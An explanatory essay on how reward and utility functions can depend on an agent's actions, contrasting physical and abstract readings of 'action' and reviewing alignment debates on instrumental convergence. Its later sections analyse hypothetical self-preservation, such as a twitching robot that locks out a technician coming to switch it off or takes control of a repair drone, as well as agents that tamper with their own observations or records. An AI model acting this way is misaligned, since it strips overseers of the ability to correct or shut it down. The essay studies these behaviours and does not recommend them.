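# Utility functions over an AI system's actions: physical memory states or the abstract decision problem

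## What does it mean for a reward to depend on an action?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward, a numerical score. The people who set up the reward can make it depend on the situation that results, on the action itself, or on both. For example, a walking robot may earn points for the distance it covers and lose points for every hard push of its motors. Writers on AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their designers intend, also discuss agents that value their own actions and what such an agent would do if someone tried to switch it off.

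An action is a symbol in a textbook formula, but in a running machine it also involves a physical event, such as a few bits flipping in a memory cell or a current reaching a motor. A score for actions could refer to the symbol or to the physical event, and the two can stop matching once a machine can interfere with its own parts.

### Markov decision processes

The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, it takes the form of a loop. At time step t the agent receives a state sₜ, a description of its surroundings, and selects an action aₜ from a fixed set of options. One step later a reward rₜ₊₁ arrives, together with the next state sₜ₊₁. To write down a particular MDP you need five things:

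- a set of states S;
- a set of actions A, which may differ from state to state;
- transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s;
- a reward function R, which gives a number at each step;
- a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

"Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. The chapter treats this as a requirement on the state, which must include everything about the past that still affects the future. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action based on what it has seen so far. In an MDP, that rule can rely on the current state alone.

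One of the chapter's examples is a robot that collects empty cans in an office. It has two states, high battery and low battery. It can search for cans, wait for somebody to bring one, or, when the battery is low, go back and recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the robot searches on a low battery, the battery may run out and someone has to rescue it, which gives a reward of −3 and returns it to the high battery state. These actions are high-level, but the framework also handles actions as small as setting the voltage on a single motor.

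### How much the future counts

The agent maximises the expected value of the return, a discounted sum of rewards:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

With γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and the agent is myopic. As γ approaches 1 the agent becomes farsighted. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the discount factor two jobs. It keeps the sum finite when the interaction never ends, and it favours reaching a goal sooner: at γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. There is also another way to look at the number. Discounting by γ amounts to assuming a chance of 1 − γ, at every step, that the interaction ends. With steps of a tenth of a second and γ = 0.95, the agent expects to last about two seconds. (That chance is a constant. No action in the model raises or lowers it, so an agent cannot avoid this kind of ending, however farsighted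 it is.)

Most agents cannot see the whole state. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) models this with a hidden state and observations that depend on it, perhaps with noise. In a maze, the agent may see a door that looks just like many others, so it has to use its history, the sequence of actions and observations up to now. It can condense the history into a belief state, a probability for each possible hidden state, which it updates by Bayes' rule after every observation. The agent can act optimally using only its belief state, though Murphy warns that computing the belief state and the optimal policy is intractable. The history includes the agent's own actions because they help it interpret what it sees, as when a blank wall means something different after a left turn than after a right turn.

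### Three ways to write the reward

Researchers write the reward function in three forms. R(s) takes only the state, R(s, a) takes the state and the action, and R(s, a, s′) takes the next state as well.

The can-collecting robot seems to need all three arguments. Searching on a low battery pays for the cans it finds if the battery lasts and −3 if it doesn't, and only s′ shows which of the two happened. Averaging gets rid of s′:

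R(s, a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) · R(s, a, s′), summed over all s′

Suppose the battery lasts nine times in ten and a search then brings in two cans on average. Searching on a low battery has an expected immediate reward of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−3) = 1.5. An agent that maximises expected return can use only this number when it compares immediate rewards, because it must choose before it knows how the search turns out. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses R(s, a) in decisions for a similar reason, namely that the agent can influence transitions and rewards only through its action. The longer form helps agents that learn a model of their environment predict the reward of a particular transition.

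Reducing the reward to R(s) is harder, because two actions in the same state can call for different rewards even when they lead to the same place. Engineers include the action in the reward to capture this difference. In Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah*, the documentation for a simulated running robot, the reward is forward speed minus a control cost that penalizes thrashing about. The control cost is 0.1 times the sum of the squared entries of the action. Those entries are joint torques, each between −1 and 1, as Farama Foundation lists them for a multi-agent version of the same robot. A full push at one joint therefore reduces the reward by 0.1 per step and a half push by only 0.025, so two half pushes are penalized less than one full push.

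A reward that depends on the action is in slight tension with the advice in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* that a reward should convey what the agent is to achieve and leave open how. The same chapter suggests a small penalty for jerky motion in a robot arm, so Sutton and Barto evidently don't apply the advice strictly. Such penalties are sensible because drained batteries and worn gearboxes are real costs to the robot's owner, and they are easy to measure through the action.

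Rewards for walking robots can measure both the policy's output and what happens at the motors. In *Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion with Compliant Feet* (2026), the action is a list of twelve target positions, one per joint, which a separate controller turns into torques. The reward penalizes the squared torques and the squared change from one action to the next. *FT-WBC* (2026), on a legged robot that also handles objects, uses the same two penalties, the first to limit large torques and the second to keep actions smooth. The torque penalty depends on what happened at the motors, while the smoothness penalty depends only on the numbers the policy sent out.

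### Moving the action into the state

The smoothness penalty depends on the previous action, which is not in s or a unless the modeller adds it to the state. Adding it is always legitimate. Murphy notes that the Markov assumption does not limit generality, because a modeller can enlarge the state until the assumption holds. Enlarging the state this way can also turn a reward on actions into a reward on states alone.

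Take two rooms, Left and Right, and two actions, stay and move. Moves never fail. Staying in Left pays 0, staying in Right pays 1, and moving costs 1 in either direction. No function of the room alone reproduces these payments, since an agent standing in Right may have just earned a point or just lost one. Now let the state record the last action along with the room:

| Enlarged state (room, last action) | What the agent did | Reward |
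|---|---|---|
| Left, stay | stayed in Left | 0 |
| Left, move | came from Right | −1 |
| Right, stay | stayed in Right | +1 |
| Right, move | came from Left | −1 |

Each enlarged state has one reward, so the reward formula no longer includes the action. With γ = 0.9, an agent that starts in Left, moves once and then stays put gets a total discounted reward of −1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 8, while one that never moves gets 0. These totals are the same in both versions as long as the agent receives the reward on entering the new state. Below γ = 0.5, the total for moving is negative, so the agent never leaves Left. If moves sometimes failed, the last action would no longer show where the agent had been, and the state would have to include the previous room too.

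The difference between rewarding actions and rewarding states is therefore smaller than it looks, and depends a good deal on what the modeller chose to count as state. Once the state includes the last action, "move" is both a choice and an entry in a record that still exists one step later. That record is accurate by definition in the model, because the transition function copies the action into it, but a record in a physical memory chip could be wrong.

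Enlarging the state can also make new tasks expressible. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) allows all three forms of reward but no dependence on history, and proves that no such reward can express some tasks. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) describes one of that paper's counterexamples, in which there are two states and two actions, and the task is to take a different action in each state. Two policies do this. If the agent visits both states and a reward makes both policies optimal, then both actions are optimal in each state, so the policies that take the same action everywhere are optimal too. If the state includes the last action, a reward can give a bonus for differing from it without depending on history.

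### Utility functions by domain

A reward function scores single steps, while a utility function ranks whole outcomes by assigning each a number. Outcomes can be defined in several ways. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, an essay on how agents might model themselves, sorts utility functions by what they take as input. A paperclip maximiser, which values the number of paperclips in the universe, has a utility function over states of the environment. A game-playing agent that values the sight of a high score has one over observations. "Twitch-bot", which has no sensors or memory, can only twitch or not twitch and values only twitching, so its utility function is over actions. A bot that cares only about inner peace has a utility function over its own internal state. The essay describes pure action-valuers as rare and gives deontologists, people who judge acts by rules rather than results,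 as a human example.

The theory of idealised agents works mostly with histories. Its best-known agent is Marcus Hutter's AIXI, which treats every computable environment as a program, gives shorter programs more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer could run it. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, presents AIXI as one member of a larger family. A utility function u gives each history h of actions and observations a number between 0 and 1, and two equations then fix what the agent does:

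v(h) = w · u(h) + max over actions a of v(ha)

v(ha) = Σ ρ(o | ha) · v(hao), summed over observations o

Here w is the discount weight of the step, and ρ(o | ha) is the probability the agent assigns to seeing o after history h and action a. The value of a history is its own utility plus the value of the best next action, and the value of an action is the average value of the histories it may lead to.

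For AIXI, u(h) is the latest reward, which arrives as part of the latest observation. The history also includes the actions, but u doesn't use them. The same is true of what Hibbard calls goal-seeking agents, whose utility depends only on the sequence of observations. A utility function that uses the full history can also assign value to having pressed a button, regardless of what appeared on the screen afterwards.

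Hibbard proposes a "model-based" utility function. The agent first infers a model of its environment from the history, then computes utility from the model's internal states. This is about as close as an agent can come to valuing world states it never sees directly. Hibbard was responding to Ring and Orseau's argument that reward-seeking and goal-seeking agents would falsify their own observations if they had a device for it. He remarks that their argument is not a complete proof, and his own rests on examples. His utility function also needs actions as input, because an agent cannot infer a model from its observations without taking into account what it did to get them. The actions serve as evidence, and the agent need not value any of them. In another variant of AIXI, the utility function takes as input the program that runs the world and the agent's sequence of actions, which together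 determine everything that happens. "A utility function that takes actions as input" thus covers both twitch-bot and agents that don't care which actions they take, as long as the world ends up in a state they value.

### The agent outside its own model

In p(s′ | s, a), the state is part of the model, while the action is a separate argument supplied from outside. The function has a value for every available action in every state, so using the model means assuming that something is always there to choose an action. No variable stands for the processor that computes the action, or for its memory or power supply. This has an odd result in the example of the can-collecting robot, whose battery runs flat, somebody rescues it, and it chooses again at the next step, without passing through a state in which nothing can choose. A modeller can add a "broken" state with no way out, but the formula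 still takes an action as an argument there.

*Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment. Under this rule, a robot's motors and sensors are outside the agent, and the computation of the reward is too, even if it happens inside the robot's body. Where to draw the line between agent and environment is partly a matter of convenience. For example, a driver's actions could be presses on the pedals, torques at the tyres, muscle twitches, or choices of where to go.

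Alignment researchers use the term "Cartesian boundary", after Descartes's separation of mind from matter, for an assumed line between agent and environment that only actions and observations cross. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses two characters to explain what this assumption leaves out. Alexei plays a video game by pressing buttons and watching the screen, and he never has to think about his own brain because it is not in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change, so her choice of action is also a fact about that world.

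Emmy is an embedded agent, which means that it is part of the world it acts on and that the world can alter it. *Embedded Agency* lists four features of such agents: they lack well-defined input and output channels, they are smaller than their environment, they can reason about and improve themselves, and they are made of the same sort of parts as everything around them. Like Alexei, AIXI is not embedded. It considers only computable environments and is not computable itself, so it could not exist in any world it considers.

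Like Emmy, every real computer is part of its environment, but that often makes no practical difference. No sequence of joint torques lets the simulated cheetah reach the machine that runs its policy. Treating the agent as separate from its environment is a much worse approximation for a program that can edit files on its own server.

### Instrumental convergence

An instrumental incentive is a reason to bring something about because it helps to achieve something else. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals share many of these incentives, such as staying in operation, gaining resources and keeping others from changing their goals. A paperclip maximiser makes no more paperclips once someone switches it off, and a can collector picks up no more cans, so each has a reason to prevent its shutdown. Hibbard reports that Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008,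 without mathematics, that AI agents will try to preserve their utility functions and protect them from corruption by other agents. Hibbard himself argued, under some standard assumptions, that agents able to modify their own utility functions would choose not to. *Embedded Agency* treats this incentive as an obstacle to corrigibility, which means getting an agent to allow changes to itself, or even to help with them. Researchers have since turned parts of the thesis into theorems, each with its own conditions. The informal argument also requires the agent to give weight to later steps. Twitch-bot does not, so it has no reason to guard anything beyond the present twitch. The agent's model of the world must also include its own shutdown, as an event that its actions can make more or less likely.

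## What does "action" refer to when the agent is a physical machine?

*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* defines twitch-bot's utility function as U(twitch, 0) = 1, with 0 for everything else, so only a twitch at time 0 has any utility. Suppose somebody builds the bot. A program returns the word "twitch", a processor stores a code for it in memory, a circuit sends a current to a motor, and an arm jerks. If the cable to the motor is loose, the program returns "twitch" but the arm doesn't move. The formula doesn't settle whether this outcome has utility 1 or 0, because the model doesn't include the cable.

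A pocket calculator can go wrong in a similar way. If the middle bar of its display is dead, it shows 0 for 5 + 3, although its program still returns 8. You could care about the digit displayed or the answer the program returns, and only the first gives you a reason to repair the display.

### Two formulas

On the physical reading, the utility function refers to the matter that records or carries out the action. If that is a memory cell, the formula is

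U(w) = u(f(w))

Here w is a complete world, f reads the cell in that world and gives a 0 or a 1, and u turns the result into a score. On the abstract reading the formula is

U = u(π(h))

where π is the policy, h is the history, and u scores whatever π returns for h. The policy here is the agent's code taken as a mathematical object, like a Turing machine (an idealised computer that never breaks down), together with a rule for reading off its output.

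The physical formula is a special case of a utility function over world states. A paperclip maximiser's f counts paperclips, while this one depends only on a single memory cell. The formula is the same whether or not that cell is inside the machine. *Embedded Agency* makes the related point that an embedded agent has to optimise an environment that is not a function. U(w) has no separate argument for the action, since w already contains the cell, the processor and the program running on it.

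The difference matters for work on myopic agents. One essay in *Partial Agency* (abramdemski, 2019), a series that tries to take apart the concept of agency, is about defining myopia. An agent that values only its output is appealing partly because people hope it will leave the rest of the world alone. But if "output" means a pattern of charge in a chip, the chip is part of the world, and the agent may have reasons to interfere with whatever threatens the chip.

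*Utility versus Reward function* makes a similar distinction by defining reward functions over past actions and observations, and utility functions over states of the world. The abstract formula's input resembles that of a reward function, and the physical formula is a utility function in this narrower sense.

Any goal about the world can formally be turned into a utility function over outputs by letting u be the expected value of each possible output under that goal. An agent that maximizes u then behaves exactly like one that pursues the original goal. The abstract reading therefore describes a different kind of goal only if u scores the output without evaluating its consequences. Requiring u to be simple isn't quite the right test, since a long table of correct answers is complicated but doesn't depend on consequences.

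### Hardening the memory

In one example, an agent acts twice. It first chooses whether to harden its memory, such as by switching on error correction. Then it outputs 0 or 1. An output of 1 has value 1, and an output of 0 has no value. A hardened cell always keeps what the program writes, while an unhardened cell flips with probability 10% before f reads it.

| First choice, then output | Expected utility, physical reading | Expected utility, abstract reading |
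|---|---|---|
| Harden, 1 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Skip, 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Skip, 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Harden, 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the physical reading, hardening raises the best attainable utility from 0.9 to 1.0, so the agent hardens its memory. On the abstract reading, the agent can get 1.0 with or without hardening, so it is indifferent and might harden its memory, depending on how it breaks ties. If hardening itself reduces utility slightly, the agent won't do it on the abstract reading, but on the physical reading it will as long as the reduction is less than 0.1.

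This assumes that, at the first step, the agent gives the second step full weight. With a discount factor γ, hardening is worth 0.1γ at the first step, which is zero for a myopic agent (γ = 0). So the physical reading alone doesn't imply that an agent will guard its hardware.

The readings can also disagree about the output. Suppose the cell flips with probability 90% and the agent can't harden it. The physical agent now outputs 0, because the cell will probably turn it into a 1, while the abstract agent still outputs 1. If the flip probability is p, being able to harden the cell is worth the smaller of p and 1 − p to the physical agent, so a cell that always flips is as good as one that never does, as long as the agent knows it flips.

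A full physical version must also specify when f reads the cell. Suppose an unhardened cell has a 10% chance every hour of losing its 1 for good. Without hardening, the expected utility is 0.9 if f reads the cell after one hour, but 0.9²⁴, or about 0.08, if it reads the cell after a day, so hardening then raises it by about 0.92. The physical version must also specify which cell f reads, what voltage counts as a 1, and whether a copy on another chip would do.

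The abstract formula needs none of these details, only an exact statement of what the program is. If a bit flips during the calculation, the machine may compute a 0 where the code gives a 1, but on the abstract reading the output is still 1. This is natural if you think of the policy as what the source code specifies, though odd if you think of it as whatever this particular machine tends to do.

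Both versions of the example fit into one MDP. The action a is 1, and if the cell flips, the next state s′ contains a 0. The abstract agent's reward depends on a, and the physical agent's depends on s′. An action in an MDP never fails, because the transition probabilities account for anything that can go wrong. In Hutter's framework for AIXI, the agent and the environment are two idealised computers. The agent writes its action on a tape that the environment reads, and unlike physical memory, this tape never introduces errors.

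*Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats anything the agent can't change arbitrarily as part of the environment. A memory cell that flips one time in ten therefore belongs to the environment, even though it is inside the machine's case. Applied strictly, the rule leaves only the formal output on the agent's side. The abstract reading is therefore the natural reading of *a* in the formalism, although an engineer who writes R(s, a) may well be thinking of the motors.

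### From the program's output to the log file

When the can-collecting robot goes searching, "action" could refer to at least five physical things, including a memory cell. The last column of the table is for the case where the program returns "search", each later link works 99% of the time, and no later accident makes up for an earlier one.

| What "action" refers to | In the robot | What can go wrong at this link | Expected utility |
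|---|---|---|---|
| Formal output | The program returns "search" | Nothing | 1 |
| Memory cell | A register holds the code for "search" | A bit flips | 0.99 |
| Motor signal | A voltage reaches the wheels | A cable is loose | 0.98 |
| Bodily movement | The robot rolls forward | The wheels slip on a wet floor | 0.97 |
| Later log entry | A file records a search at 14:02 | Somebody deletes the line | 0.96 |

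An agent that values the log entry could protect four links, while one that values the formal output has none to protect. Each physical candidate can occur without the ones before it. For example, somebody can push the robot across the floor or type a line into the log. An agent that can cause such an event itself has an opportunity for tampering.

A utility function over world states can also reward past conduct, as in the case of the log entry. Next week's state contains records of what happened today, much as the enlarged state in the two-room example contains the last action. An agent that values next week's state can therefore prefer one course of action today over another, even if both leave the same number of cans in the bin. On the physical reading, utility depends on the record itself, so a false record yields the same utility as a true one.

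Machines often contain several layers of control. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of a bioreactor, a vat of bacteria that produces chemicals. The agent's actions are target temperatures and stirring rates, which lower-level controllers translate into signals for heaters and motors. In a complicated robot, the high-level agent's decision can be part of the state that a lower-level agent faces, so the same number in the same register is an action for one agent and an observation for the other. Some actions may also be purely computational, such as choosing what to think about, and involve no motor signal or bodily movement.

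*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) describes mathematically how sets of actions change from one level of description to another. It starts with an agent that can choose freely from a set of available actions. It uses Chu spaces, which are roughly tables with the agent's options as rows, the environment's possibilities as columns and the outcomes as entries. For the unhardened cell, the rows are the outputs 0 and 1, and the columns are "the cell holds" and "the cell flips". Neither row has a 1 in the cell under both columns, so the agent can freely choose its output but not the cell's contents. Hardening removes the "flips" column, so choosing the output then also determines the contents.

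A formal output is easiest to identify in a system that clearly separates deciding from acting. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) treats this separation as a design pattern that inverts biological control, comparing it with the integrated feedback control of nervous systems. An animal's muscles, nerves and senses continuously influence one another, so it's hard to say where its "output" is. The abstract reading may fit some machines better than it fits animals.

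### The stamp collector

A program is no closer to its own registers than to anything outside the machine, as a thought experiment about a stamp-collecting robot shows. Some philosophers watch a robot that always picks the trade that leaves it with the most stamps. They then discover that the robot runs on a program that gets information about its inventory only through sensors. They mistakenly conclude that the robot can't really be maximising stamps, since the stamps are outside the machine, and that it must be maximising a stamp counter in its memory.

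But the program has no better access to the counter than to the stamps. Both are physical things that the program can change only by choosing actions that have the right effects. The philosophers have in effect imagined a little person in the robot's head who has direct control over everything inside the robot and only indirect control over the rest of the world.

The robot's program uses sensor data to build a model of the world, which includes an estimate of the number of stamps in the inventory. For each available action, it predicts how many stamps the robot would have afterwards, then outputs the action with the highest prediction. Somebody could build another robot whose program predicts the effect of each action on the counter and picks the action that raises the counter most. This robot would be more complicated, because it would also need a model of its own memory. It is an example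 of the physical reading, with a counter in place of the output cell.

An experimenter can tell the two robots apart by offering each a choice between one stamp and no stamp plus ten extra points on its counter. In the story, the robot takes the stamp, even when the alternative is to set the counter to its maximum. The philosophers first respond that refusing the points must itself be worth a great many points. Refusing can't earn more than the maximum, so they then suppose that each choice earns an immediate inner score before anyone can interfere with the counter. This treats the robot as valuing its actions for their own sake, although it only rates them by the stamps they lead to.

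The experiment works only if the robot understands the offer. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* points out that an agent that doesn't know it can fool its sensors will act just like one that cares about the environment. Similarly, a robot that doesn't know it has a counter would take the stamp whatever its utility function was.

The story undermines the idea that valuing a register is more inward or more modest than valuing stamps. It doesn't count against the abstract reading in the same way, because a program only has to run to return π(h) and needs no sensor or prediction. To find out whether the memory cell now holds that value, however, the program has to read the cell back, and that reading can go wrong too.

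### Where each reading falls among the four kinds of utility function

*Some Summaries of Agent Foundations Work* credits *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* to Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger. To define their four kinds of utility function (over the environment, observations, internal states and actions), they start from a POMDP and add an internal state for the agent. Four maps connect the parts of their model:

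- *decide* takes the internal state and gives an action;
- *execute* takes the environment's state and the action and gives the environment's next state;
- *observe* takes that new state and gives an observation;
- *orient* takes the observation and the old internal state and gives the new internal state.

The abstract reading is action-based. The action goes straight from *decide* to *execute*, with nothing in between that could corrupt it. The value of an output often depends on what came before, just as whether an answer is right depends on the question. Xu and Hubinger classify question-answering agents as valuing internal states and actions together, since the internal state holds the question. In the notation used above, u(π(h)) becomes u(h, π(h)).

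The physical reading is environment-based if the memory cell, motor or log file counts as part of the environment. A modeller could instead count the cell as part of the agent's internal state, as one of Xu and Hubinger's examples does with a megabyte of an agent's memory. The utility function is then internal-based, like that of the bot that values inner peace. But in their model an action can affect the internal state only through what the agent observes next, which is an awkward way to represent a repair to a chip. The hardening example is much easier to write down with the cell in the environment. If an agent instead values *seeing* a 1 when it reads the cell back, its utility function is over observations.

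Xu and Hubinger also describe "structural" agents, which come closer still to valuing the program itself. A structural agent scores each whole *decide* function, the complete mapping from internal states to actions, and follows the one with the highest score. An ordinary agent can behave in exactly the same way, differing only in how it arrives at the choice. It gets 1 for the action that the best function picks in its present internal state and 0 for any other, and it gives no weight to later steps.

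Behaviour alone seldom reveals which kind of utility function an agent has, though it can sometimes rule one out. If the whole environment is one switch and the agent flips it at every step, it can't be valuing the switch's position alone. If an agent with a fixed set of actions ever varies what it does, it can't be valuing actions alone. (Both inferences assume that there are no ties, since an agent that likes all options equally could choose any of them.) If an agent spends resources to harden its memory, it seems to value physical memory states, but an observer could insist that it values the act of hardening for its own sake, much as the philosophers did with the stamp collector. Xu and Hubinger suggest preferring the simplest utility function that accounts for the behaviour. They regard the type of utility function as a fact about how the agent models itself, so finding it would require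 looking inside the agent.

Even that answer might change. Xu and Hubinger concede that the Cartesian boundary exists in the model but not in reality. If a structural agent discovered this and came to think of itself as the entire universe, its utility function would become one over environmental states. Xu and Hubinger don't expect the agent to stop functioning, since humans kept acting after they learned that they consist of atoms, but they think it could lose the properties that made it attractive. A commenter on the essay disagrees that boundaries are unreal and cites Andrew Critch, who defines them as directed Markov blankets, sets of variables that screen off an inside from an outside. Critch's definition may well show that boundaries are real, but in a machine those variables would be physical quantities, so the definition would mostly help to decide which cell or wire the physical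 reading should refer to.

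## Will an agent that values its own actions protect its ability to act?

Twitch-bot has no reason to protect anything, because only its twitch at time 0 has any utility. A robot that gets utility from every twitch seems to have a reason to keep itself in working order, and perhaps to stop people from switching it off, because if it breaks down it loses all the twitches it would have made afterwards. Alignment researchers have argued about such a robot since 2018, many of them in the comments on a single blog post.

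### A utility function for any behaviour

In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), Rohin Shah rejects a common inference from coherence arguments, that a very intelligent AI will pursue goals in the world and have the usual instrumental incentives. Coherence arguments try to show that a rational agent must act as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function. An agent that doesn't is following a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and is certain to do better in at least one situation. Shah rejects the inference because any behaviour at all maximises some utility function.

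To find that function for a policy π, define

U(h, a) = 1 if π would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows π gets 1 at every step, which is the most any policy can get. For a robot that always twitches, U is 1 for twitching and 0 for everything else. Shah also describes an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A" and an agent that follows a huge table with a randomly generated action for every history. None of these agents is goal-directed in the everyday sense. He argues that such an agent could even be intelligent, if some part of it predicted the future very accurately but had no influence on its actions.

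On the abstract reading, U is a utility function over actions, but an odd one, because you have to know the policy before you can write it down. A second robot might bolt itself to the floor in its first step and twitch from then on. The same recipe gives it 1 for the bolting and 1 for each later twitch, so it maximises its utility function as perfectly as the first robot does. You can't use the construction to predict whether a robot will protect itself, because that behaviour is one of the inputs.

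The argument therefore blocks a shortcut from "rational" to "dangerous", but it doesn't show that agents with utility functions over actions are safe. Shah himself expects goal-directed behaviour, most of the time, from an agent that contains an explicit utility function and maximises it, since a function has to be fairly simple for anyone to write it out. He also agrees wholeheartedly that nobody would build the twitching robot. (Commenters were still arguing in 2026 about whether training could produce preferences of this kind.)

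### When one wrong action can save the robot

The construction has to be changed if the interaction can end. Shah points to an earlier version of it in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, by Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018). They propose using a user's feedback to train a model of what the user wants, and then training an agent on that model's rewards. To show that a suitable reward function exists, they take the set H of all histories in which the agent behaves as intended. If H isn't empty, you can reward the agent every few steps if and only if its history so far is in H, and the best policy will then behave as intended. They present this only as an existence proof, and warn that a real reward model may be unable to represent such a function or to learn it from a reasonable amount of feedback.

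One of the paper's co-authors pointed out under the post that rewarding a history in H differs from rewarding each action that the policy would take. Suppose the twitching robot stands on a table that is unsteady for a single step. A twitch at that step knocks the robot off and ends the episode, while a pause would be safe. With a discount factor of 0.9, the choice looks like this:

- If each correct action earns 1, twitching earns 1 and then nothing. Pausing earns 0 at first and then 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, because "always twitch" still prescribes twitching after a history with a pause in it. The robot pauses.
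- If one deviation forfeits all later reward, twitching still earns 1 and pausing earns 0. The robot twitches and falls off the table.

So in the first version, "always twitch" isn't optimal under the utility function that was supposed to make it optimal. Shah agreed and explained that he had assumed an interaction that never ends, where both versions work. The two versions have quite different implications for self-protection. If the robot gets a reward for each correct action and the rewards are added up, it can be worthwhile to take a wrong action now in order to survive and take more correct ones later. If only an unbroken record of correct actions counts, self-protection is worthless to this robot, because any step it spends protecting itself breaks the record.

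### Twitching and trying to twitch

A commenter objected that the robot could still be a threat. If it were trying to maximise the probability of twitching in the future, it would have to account for breakdowns and might seek control of resources to prevent them. The commenter also asked how the utility adds up over time, and whether it was 1 for every twitch with no discounting.

Shah replied that he hadn't used a utility function to define the robot. He had in mind something like a random number generator connected to motor controls. An observer can describe this device as maximising utility, but nothing in it estimates the chance of future twitches or looks for ways to raise it. If it breaks, it stops, and the observer can keep the description by saying that the robot must have assigned utility 1 to breaking at that moment. Shah agreed that a superintelligent agent that did try to twitch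 as much as possible would be dangerous.

The two machines in this exchange look alike until something threatens them. One just twitches, while the other uses a model of the world to predict how much twitching each option leads to and picks the option that leads to the most. Only the second values its actions in a sense that helps you predict what it will do in a new situation.

Two agents can behave identically but differ internally, and Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, thinks the argument should focus on that internal difference. She compares two couples in parked cars. One couple is enjoying sitting there, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Both cars are stationary, but you would expect the second to drive off eventually. Similarly, a creature that twitches on the ground may have preferences that the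 twitching doesn't satisfy. If it notices the conflict and can change itself, its behaviour will change too, even though an observer could always have described the twitching as coherent.

Grace guesses that creatures that sort out their preferences in this way will rarely end up valuing one exact series of twitches. She expects most to start with more ordinary preferences, such as for money or points, and end up with a tidier version of those. She considers this plausible but says nobody knows how strong the pressure is. It may not apply at all to something without preferences, like the random number generator.

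Fernandez, in a 2019 reply to Shah, proposes a test for whether a utility function is a useful description. The test compares two programs that predict the twitching robot's behaviour. One prints "twitch" over and over. The other simulates the world, works out the consequences of every option, and picks the best under a utility function that gives 1 to whatever the twitches actually lead to. The second program is much longer and predicts no better, so by this test the robot isn't goal-directed. A robot that interrupted its twitching to mend a cable would do better, because "it maximises twitches" is a short explanation of both the twitching and the repair.

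Shah answered that such a test partly measures what the observer knows. Many people without technical training, including some of his relatives, understand their laptops best as machines that pursue goals, but they have no reason to fear that the laptops will take over the world. This seems right about laptops, though it's less of a problem if the test compares the shortest accurate programs instead of the explanations that someone happens to think of.

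### A planner that always twitches

Another commenter gave a utility function for a robot that really does plan ahead and still does nothing but twitch:

U = Σ (1/3)ᵗ · (1 if the robot takes the twitch action at step t, 0 otherwise), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

A twitch now is worth 1. All later twitches together are worth at most 1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + … = 1/2. If the robot gives up the present twitch to improve its future, it loses 1 and gains at most 1/2, so it twitches. At the next step both numbers are a third as large, so it twitches again. The weight 1/3 is a discount factor. Any discount factor γ below 1/2 gives the same result, because later twitches are then worth at most γ/(1 − γ), which is less than 1.

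Unlike the utility function built from a policy, this one can be written as a single line in a planning program and doesn't mention the policy. The robot gives some weight to the future, but never enough to skip a twitch for it. The objector saw that this depends on the robot being unable to twitch and do something else in the same step. Suppose it can twitch left or right, each twitch is worth 1, and twitching left also presses a button that locks out the technician coming to switch it off. The robot then twitches left, because that lets it twitch more later. A fully myopic robot, with γ = 0, would be indifferent.

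The objector also asked what would happen if damage kept the robot from twitching for a long time. There would then be no present twitch to lose, and the robot would do whatever let it twitch again soonest. That might take only a little power, the objector thought, but the resources it gathered could stay in use afterwards. For example, if the robot had taken control of a repair drone, the drone could go on acting on its behalf while the robot itself went back to twitching. (Sending the drone away would carry a risk of its own, because the robot might break down again with nobody there to repair it.)

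### "Real agents can be interfered with"

The commenter who had proposed the utility function replied that the situation can't arise in a POMDP, where the agent picks from a fixed set of actions at every step and can always choose "twitch". The objector answered, "POMDP is an abstraction. Real agents can be interfered with."

The other commenter didn't accept that a "real agent" could settle the matter. They argued that people design AI agents with some model of agency in mind, and that saying an AI has a utility function is meaningful only relative to such a model. In all the models they knew of, the agent takes one of a specified set of actions at each step. If "twitch" were sometimes missing from that set, a different utility function would work, one that rewards twitching whenever it is possible and otherwise rewards the first available action in alphabetical order.

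When the objector mentioned that a twitch requires a signal to a motor and that the connection can break, the commenter asked for a description of the process inside the robot. It would have to send the twitch signals, infer that the connection might break, and send further signals to make that less likely. For any reasonable process of this sort that has a place for a goal, the commenter claimed, some goal would make it always twitch, even if it had inferred that it could break. ("Reasonable" rules out programs that maximise expected utility except when that would mean always twitching.)

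This claim about what goals exist looks correct, but it leaves open how common such goals are and whether anybody would choose one. The objector had in mind a goal that a designer might easily write down, such as making the arm twitch as often as possible, and a robot with that goal has good reasons to look after its cable. The broken connection is the same case as the loose cable, and the robot loses a twitch only on the physical reading.

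Real machines break, but as with shutdown, a robot can plan to prevent a breakdown only if its model includes that possibility. It might learn about breakdowns later if it updates its model from experience or from a manual.

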